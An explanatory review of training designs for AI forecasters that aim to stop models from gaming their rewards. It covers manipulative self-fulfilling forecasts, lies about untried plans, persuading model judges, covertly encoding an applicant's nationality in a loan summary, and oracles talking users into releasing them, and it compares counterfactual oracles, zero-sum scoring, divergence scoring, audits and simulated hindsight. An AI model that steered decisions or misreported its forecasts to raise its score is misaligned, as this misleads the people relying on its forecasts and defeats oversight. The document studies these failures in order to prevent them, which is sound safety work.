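Removing persuasive language from a forecast would probably do little to protect its judges if the plausible reasons stayed. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 29.7% with a plain explanation and 29.9% with one written to persuade. More rhetorical explanations didn't mislead the judges more than less rhetorical ones. Generic text that gave no reason specific to the answer didn't lower the rejection rate as the explanations did.

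With a plain explanation, the judges also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6% instead of 23.3%), and on average their ability to tell right from wrong didn't clearly change. Training compares different answers, so with judges this lenient it would reinforce the ones with explanations that sound right. The leniency wouldn't affect which forecast got the best mark if every forecast came with an equally plausible explanation. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted the effect in the main test, though Luna didn't on a second set of images. The warnings and other remedies Cai and colleagues tried gave only limited protection.

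If the grader sees just the number, she can only compare it with her own estimate, so training would teach the model to predict her opinion. A word limit on the model's explanation is a compromise. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its advantage over the coached debaters, though it was still as persuasive as they were.

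It is easier to hide who wrote the forecast. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that model judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and both over those labelled as a language model's. They also preferred answers dated 2025 to ones dated 1950. Removing such labels loses little useful information, although a date is sometimes evidence about a source.

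*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that model judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to use several of them. The paper gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 the formula gives only 81.6%. A persuasive forecast could raise the correlation, because all three judges read the same text. Padding and answer order biased the stronger judges in the study less, but some bias remained.

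A critic could help more because it adds information. A second model, rewarded for finding faults in the launch forecast, could point out the five late launches. In a debate, two models argue for different forecasts in front of the grader. Both methods rely on flaws being easier to expose than to defend. That seems plausible for a missing base rate, but less so for how much a three-week delay matters, where either side could argue convincingly and neither could prove its case. A critic rewarded for lowering the grader's opinion of the forecast might also exaggerate. Wen and colleagues note that most research on critics and debate hasn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

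The grader must still be open to argument, because one who ignored the five late launches the critic cited would be no safer than one who believed everything in the forecast. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models deciding hard legal cases, some smaller models were difficult to persuade, apparently because they struggled to evaluate the competing arguments.

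Checking claims against a source is the most reliable protection where a source exists. It would have exposed the false claims about televisions, and full access to the passage probably explains much of the improvement that Chandna and colleagues saw. Someone checking the launch forecast also has to search the records herself, because every fact in a selective forecast may be true. But in March she cannot look up how much weight the payments delay deserves, so a forecaster that can no longer win approval with false facts could still win it by arguing for the wrong weight.

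## Designs that use outcomes without rewarding influence over them

Nobody can look up in March how much a three-week delay matters, but the launch will give some evidence by June. Several proposals therefore keep the outcome in the reward but try to keep the model from gaining by influencing it. Each breaks the causal path from answer to reward at a different point.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

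Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. In all other cases, the oracle gets zero reward and its episode ends before people read the answer. The reward is

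$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity it predicts, $S$ is a proper scoring rule, and $I_E$ is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer can't change $F$, so the oracle scores best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

Suppose the company hides 1% of its launch forecasts. As before, a launch has a 50% chance if nobody sees a forecast and a chance of $0.2 + 0.4p$ if the manager reads $p$. The expected reward is then $-0.01\,[(p-0.5)^2 + 0.25]$.

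| Forecast | Expected Brier score when hidden | Chance of shipping when the manager reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 20% |
| 33% | 0.278 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 40% |

A forecast of 0% no longer gives the model an advantage, because the launches it discourages don't count. But when the manager reads a forecast of 50%, the actual chance is then 40%, so the forecast is wrong whenever anyone uses it.

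Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6, and only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

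A forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes may be exactly what people want as a warning, since a manager can use it to decide whether to intervene. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a future risk should ideally prove false because people act on it.

The main drawback is slow data collection. Only one launch in a hundred produces a reward, so collecting 80 scored outcomes would take about 8,000 launches, or 2,000 years at four a year. Hiding half of the forecasts from managers would cut this to 40 years, but managers would have to work without them. Training on settled questions avoids the wait and also gives no reward for influence, though last year's launches may differ from this year's in ways that randomly hidden ones would not.

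*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the answers are hidden only in the oracle's model of the world. Nobody has to withhold real answers, but the forecasts depend on how well the model represents a world where they are hidden.

### When the hidden case differs from normal use

The oracle learns to predict what happens when people get no answer. If managers are used to forecasts, a missing one may alarm them. Suppose they respond by adding engineers, which raises the chance of shipping to 80%. The oracle then learns to answer 80%. Managers who see that answer leave their plans alone, so their chance of shipping is only 52%. The forecast is 28 points too high even though nothing rewarded manipulation.

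Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against the similar mistake of asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is hidden.

The draw must also be unpredictable. If the model could tell which forecasts managers would read, the reward would give it no incentive to make those forecasts honest. The automatic scorer has to be secure too, because an inaccurate answer that corrupted it could earn a high reward.

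Armstrong later offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles, in a 2019 forum post titled *Contest*. One commenter suggested asking for the message that the users would most want to send back after a week without the oracle's answer. The same commenter then warned that whoever controls that message when the answer is hidden can influence people when it is shown. For example, if managers asked in March for the text of June's status report, a project sponsor who wrote misleading reports could already mislead them in March. The oracle would pass on the manipulation even though it would not be rewarded for doing so.

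A company could make the hidden case more like normal use by showing managers the previous version's forecast while scoring the new version's unseen answer. Successive versions would then approach the self-consistent 33%, as they do under refitting. Every launch would produce a score, and every manager would get a forecast. This variant is an inference from the arithmetic, and it would fail if a model chose its answers to improve later versions' scores, because managers will see its answers when the next version is scored.

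### Restricting the oracle to a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People read the answer, and the oracle is rewarded according to what happens next. The design limits what the oracle can do with an answer, but the oracle can still gain reward by influencing the outcome.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers was meant to keep it from talking its users into releasing it, and the limit does make that harder. It does much less to keep the oracle from influencing the launch. Suppose the oracle can answer only "yes" or "no" and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the launch has a 60% chance after "yes" and a 20% chance after "no", then "yes" is right 60% of the time and "no" 80%. An oracle that maximizes its expected reward therefore says "no", which lowers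 the chance of a launch from 50% to 20%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this limit. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it, and consider the worst questions to be those where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. They also require that the oracle's objective cover only its current answer, since a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful message. Two oracles that each supply half of an answer could also produce such a message if neither is rewarded until people have read both halves.

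### Forecasting each plan separately

If a forecast affects the launch only by changing the manager's plan, the model can give her a forecast for each plan. Once she has chosen a plan, the forecast has no further effect on the launch. Boeken and colleagues call such a target *forecast-invariant*. In their Covid-19 example, no single forecast is correct, but a pair can be if one predicts few cases with social distancing and the other predicts many without it.

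The plans have to capture everything the forecast changes. If the team also hears the forecasts and gets discouraged, the chance of shipping under each plan still depends on what the forecasts were. Showing them only to the manager would help. Describing the plans in more detail would also help, because "drop the payments feature" doesn't specify how many engineers she moves. Hudson proves that a decision-maker can search a long list of detailed plans by repeatedly halving it, so 1,024 plans take about ten comparisons.

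A new problem arises because only the chosen plan produces an outcome. Suppose the launch has a 50% chance if the manager drops the payments feature and a 25% chance if she keeps it. These probabilities come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm. If the model reports both honestly, she drops the feature and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the model instead reports 20% for dropping it and an honest 25% for keeping it, she keeps it and the expected score is 0.19, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

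The lie halves her chance of shipping and improves the model's score. Nobody can check the 20%, because she never tries that plan. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such lies when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the plan that looks best.

A rule that values some outcomes more than others can prevent it. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster rewarded according to the manager's actual benefit scores best when the manager picks the best plan, and that a small accuracy bonus makes the forecaster report its true estimate of that plan's chance of success. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in benefit between any two plans. This design still rewards influence, but towards outcomes that score higher on the measure of benefit. The trainer therefore has to specify what the manager wants. A reward of 1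 for shipping on time, for example, would again favour a plan that exhausted the team.

### The cost of sometimes choosing another plan

The manager could make every forecast testable by occasionally choosing at random, but this isn't enough by itself. If she takes the better-looking plan 99% of the time and the other plan 1%, the lie still has a better expected score than honesty (0.189 against 0.249, where lower is better).

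The 2011 method of Chen and colleagues, which Boeken and colleagues analyse, also divides each score by the probability of choosing the plan that produced it. If a plan with a 1% chance is chosen, its score is multiplied by 100, so every plan counts equally on average. In the example, honesty has the better (lower) expected total, 0.4375 compared with 0.5275 for the lie.

Trying the worse plan 1% of the time lowers the manager's overall chance of shipping only from 50% to 49.75%. But the method would also require her to try every other plan on the list, including one that skipped the security review and might expose customers' data. Hudson doubts that people can commit to choosing sufficiently bad actions at random, or that they know exactly how likely they are to choose each action.

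The scores would also be very noisy. Most would be below 1, but when the 20% forecast for dropping the feature is tested, it would score 64 if the product ships and 4 if it doesn't. At four launches a year, a plan with a 1% chance of being chosen would be used about once every 25 years.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters predict the result of each plan and to pay each one only for doing better than the others. With two, the score of forecaster $i$ is

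$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, y) - s(p_{j,a}, y),$$

where $a$ is the chosen plan, $y$ is the outcome, $p_{i,a}$ and $p_{j,a}$ are the two forecasts for that plan, and $s$ is an ordinary proper scoring rule. Steering the manager towards a predictable plan helps both forecasters equally, so the gain cancels.

Suppose she believes the more favourable forecast for each plan and then picks the plan that looks best. Both forecasters honestly give 25% for keeping the payments feature. The table shows their expected negative Brier scores, where higher is better.

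| Chance given for dropping the feature | Plan she picks | Score of forecaster A | Score of forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says 50%, B says 50% | Drop it | 0 | 0 |
| A says 20%, B says 50% | Drop it | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| A says 20%, B says 20% | Keep it | 0 | 0 |

If both lie, either one can gain 0.09 by telling the truth, so the joint lie isn't stable. Exaggeration fails too. If A claimed that keeping the feature gave an 80% chance, the manager would keep it, and B's honest forecast of 25% would beat A's by about 0.30.

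Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the manager chooses her best plan and all forecasters report that plan's chance honestly. An equilibrium here is a situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing its report while the others keep theirs the same. The result requires at least two forecasters, all of whom know the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones have this property, so a developer is unlikely to get it by accident.

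Forecasts for rejected plans are less reliable, because a forecaster gains nothing by lying about them but often loses nothing either. The manager can give forecasters a reason to be honest about these plans by choosing at random among several plans. Under Hudson's conditions, she can limit the draw to plans she would accept, so she never has to try the one that skips the security review. Another of Hudson's rules gives forecasters a reason to be honest about all plans by always choosing one on which they disagree. This rule works poorly when forecasts contain small errors, because real forecasters nearly always disagree slightly and she would end up choosing almost at random.

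The assumption that everyone knows the truth also matters in training. If two copies of a model overlook the same late launches, they make identical forecasts and score zero, and there is no better-informed competitor whose forecast would reveal the mistake. Training can still correct the mistake if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed, because a small improvement then earns a positive score.

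The scheme also depends on having a forecast for each plan. With only a single forecast for the launch, zero-sum scoring would reward a forecaster for moving the chance of launch away from its rival's forecast. Suppose the manager sees only A's forecast, $p$, and the chance of launch is $0.033 + 0.9p$. If A and B both say 33%, they are right and both score zero. If A says 100% and B still says 33%, the chance rises to 93%, and A beats B by about 0.36 because B's forecast is now much further off.

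In Hudson's toy environment, zero-sum training kept the models from learning to steer the decision-maker. The models became more accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. The findings held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the method of combining forecasts and the number of forecasters. Nobody has yet shown that these findings hold for language models forecasting real events.

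### Measuring the gap with repeated outcomes

A discouraging forecast improves the expected Brier score because it makes the launch's outcome less uncertain. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the *divergence*, the gap between the forecast and the chance that results from it. Nobody observes that chance directly, but several outcomes under the same forecast can give an estimate that is right on average.

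For two launches with outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$, their formula reduces to the product of the two errors:

$$(p-y_1)(p-y_2).$$

If each launch independently has a chance $q$, the product averages $(p-q)^2$, with no term for uncertainty. In the launch example, the expected penalty is 0.04 for a forecast of 0% and zero for 33%, so the honest forecast scores better. A single pair can still be misleading. If one product ships and the other doesn't, a forecast of 33% gets a penalty of −0.22, which is lower than the zero that a perfect forecast gets on average. The company would need about 210 pairs with each forecast for the difference between 0% and 33% to be significant at the usual 5% level.

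Chance must also affect the two launches independently. If both launches depend on the same payments supplier and are always either both on time or both late, then $y_1 = y_2$ and the product is the ordinary Brier score, which again rewards discouraging the teams.

Boeken and colleagues prove that the method works whenever a correct forecast exists, even when the forecast directly affects the event. It doesn't help choose between several correct forecasts. A forecaster can also lie without penalty about a plan that the manager then rejects, because the forecast for that plan is never scored. But lying no longer gains anything, since an honest forecast of a hard-to-predict plan already has zero expected penalty. Boeken and colleagues tested their estimates on synthetic data, not on trained language models.

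### Adding an audit

Chan keeps the ordinary score and adds a penalty if an audit finds that the forecaster misreported. In his model, the expected penalty grows with the squared distance between the forecast and the underlying chance, which in the launch example is 1/3. If the penalty is $w$ times that squared distance, his formula gives a best forecast of

$$\frac13 - \frac{0.133}{2w+0.4}.$$

Without audits, the best forecast is 0%. It rises to 24% if $w$ is 0.5, 30% if $w$ is 2 and 32% if $w$ is 5, but never reaches 33%. Chan therefore suggests giving the forecaster a fixed reward and deducting only the audit penalty, so that the outcome no longer affects the reward and the honest forecast is the best one.

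Chan sees two weaknesses in audits: it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm for failing one, and the auditor must be able to recognise the true probability. In reinforcement learning, the penalty could simply be a lower reward. The second problem is harder, because an auditor who already knew the chance of a launch wouldn't need a forecast. An auditor who judged by plausibility would be in the same position as the grader in March, and could pass a bad forecast because its explanation was persuasive. Audits are more promising for catching a mismatch between a model's public forecast and its own records, such as a 0% forecast on the dashboard and a 33% estimate in its notes. Chan provides proofs and numerical plots but did not train a forecaster.

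### The dispute over simulated hindsight

Simulation could supply an outcome on the day of the answer and show what would have happened under the plans the manager rejected. Liang and colleagues recommend it because, in their shopping experiments, evaluators who saw simulated consequences rewarded honest chatbots more reliably than evaluators who judged without seeing them. Farquhar and colleagues call that work a risk because, they argue, rewarding simulated consequences brings back multi-step reward hacking. They point to the test in which their model learned to steer a frozen decision-maker. They would keep simulated consequences out of the approval and use other methods against flattery and similar single-step tricks.

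The two experiments cover different failures. The chatbots could win approval by lying about a fact the evaluator couldn't see, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, and the simulation revealed that fact. In the loan task, the simulated outcome was itself the problem, because a summary that covertly conveyed the applicant's nationality led to more accurate decisions. Seeing the decision turn out well would not have exposed the hidden information.

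The loan experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether this counts as multi-step hacking. Farquhar and colleagues report that under ordinary training, the model first learned a trick that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision, and only later a better one that needed more. With the frozen model, the summaries worked through their positive or negative tone, to which that model already reacted.

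Whether simulated hindsight is safe depends partly on what the simulator's prompt includes. Liang and colleagues note that developers can keep the world model, which simulates the result of a purchase, independent by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The chatbot can still change what the customer does, but its claims about a television can't improve the screen in the simulation.

In the earlier example, the advice to drop the payments feature is worth +1 if it works and −1 if it fails. It has a 40% chance of working, so its real value to her averages −0.2. If an independent simulator wrongly estimates that chance at 60%, the advice earns +0.2 in simulation, and no claim by the adviser can raise that. Independence stops the adviser from creating errors in the simulator, but training can still teach the adviser to exploit errors already there.

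It also matters whether the simulation includes the reader's reaction. For a launch forecast, the answer decides what training rewards:

| What the simulation does with the forecast | Forecast with the best score |
|---|---|
| Simulates the launch without showing anyone the forecast, then computes the Brier score | 50% |
| Shows the forecast to a simulated manager and team, then computes the Brier score | 0% |
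| Shows them the forecast, repeats the launch many times and scores only the gap | 33% |

The first set-up works like a counterfactual oracle without the long wait, and the last applies divergence scoring to outcomes that are easy to repeat. In both, the forecasts are only as good as the simulator. If the simulator also read the model's explanation, an argument that the payments feature was hopeless might lead it to simulate a delay.

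Advice does nothing until somebody follows it, so an adviser's outcomes depend on how people react to the advice. The trainer can still pass only the simulated manager's decision to the world model and withhold the adviser's text. However, training could still reward wording that pushes the manager towards a decision with good visible results and hidden harm. Liang and colleagues' *oracle hindsight*, which gives the evaluator the full set of outcome information, would expose some of that harm, such as when a chatbot never mentioned a cheaper product. It would not expose harm that the simulator leaves out.

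Liang and colleagues therefore have the better evidence for one-off advice whose harm shows up in its consequences, while Farquhar and colleagues have it for tasks where a forbidden method can go unnoticed because the measured result is good. Neither group tested forecasts of open questions, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture a complex, multi-stage process.

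### The designs compared

The table assumes that the model can affect the event only through its answer. A model that could also close tickets in the project tracker could still raise its score by doing so under several of these designs. In a zero-sum contest, for example, closing a ticket would give a forecaster information that its rival lacked.

| Design | What the reward depends on | Does influencing the event pay? | Does persuading a judge pay? | How researchers have tested it |
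|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward on settled questions | The forecast and a past outcome | No | No | Several trained language models |
| Outcome reward on open questions | The forecast and a later outcome | Yes, if readers can affect the event, though less if several answers share one outcome | No | Language models whose forecasts nobody needed to read |
| Market price as the target | A price recorded before anyone sees the forecast | No | No | Small language models |
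| Approval at answer time | An overseer's opinion | Only if she rewards the score she expects | Yes | Chatbots and question-answering models, with human raters |
| Reasoning rubric | Grades for evidence and inference | Only if the criteria favour it | Yes, by appearing to meet the criteria | One forecasting system on two sets of questions |
| MONA | Immediate reward and approval at each step | Not through later steps, but yes if the immediate reward is an outcome score | Yes | Coding, loan and grid tasks, but no forecasting |
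| Counterfactual oracle | Outcomes after hidden answers | No | No, if the automatic scorer is secure | A small network predicting fictional profits |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | The outcome after people read an answer from a short list | Yes, within the list | Little room for it | No experiment |
| Payment by the manager's benefit | How well the chosen plan turns out for her | Yes, in the direction the measure favours | No | Proofs |
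| Random choice with weighted scores | The chosen plan's outcome and its probability of being chosen | No, if the plans capture all influence | No | Proofs and synthetic data |
| Zero-sum scoring | The difference between forecasters' scores on the chosen plan | No, in equilibrium and if the plans capture all influence | No | A toy environment with eight actions |
| Divergence scoring | The estimated gap over repeated outcomes | No, if the outcomes are independent | No | Proofs and synthetic data |
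| Audits | An audit penalty, with or without an outcome score | Less as the penalty grows, and not at all with fixed pay | Yes, if it can mislead the auditor | Proofs and numerical plots |
| Simulated hindsight | An evaluator's view of simulated consequences | Yes in simulation, if it includes the reaction and rewards the result | Less than under immediate approval, if the world model can't read the answer | Small chatbots and a study with 200 people |
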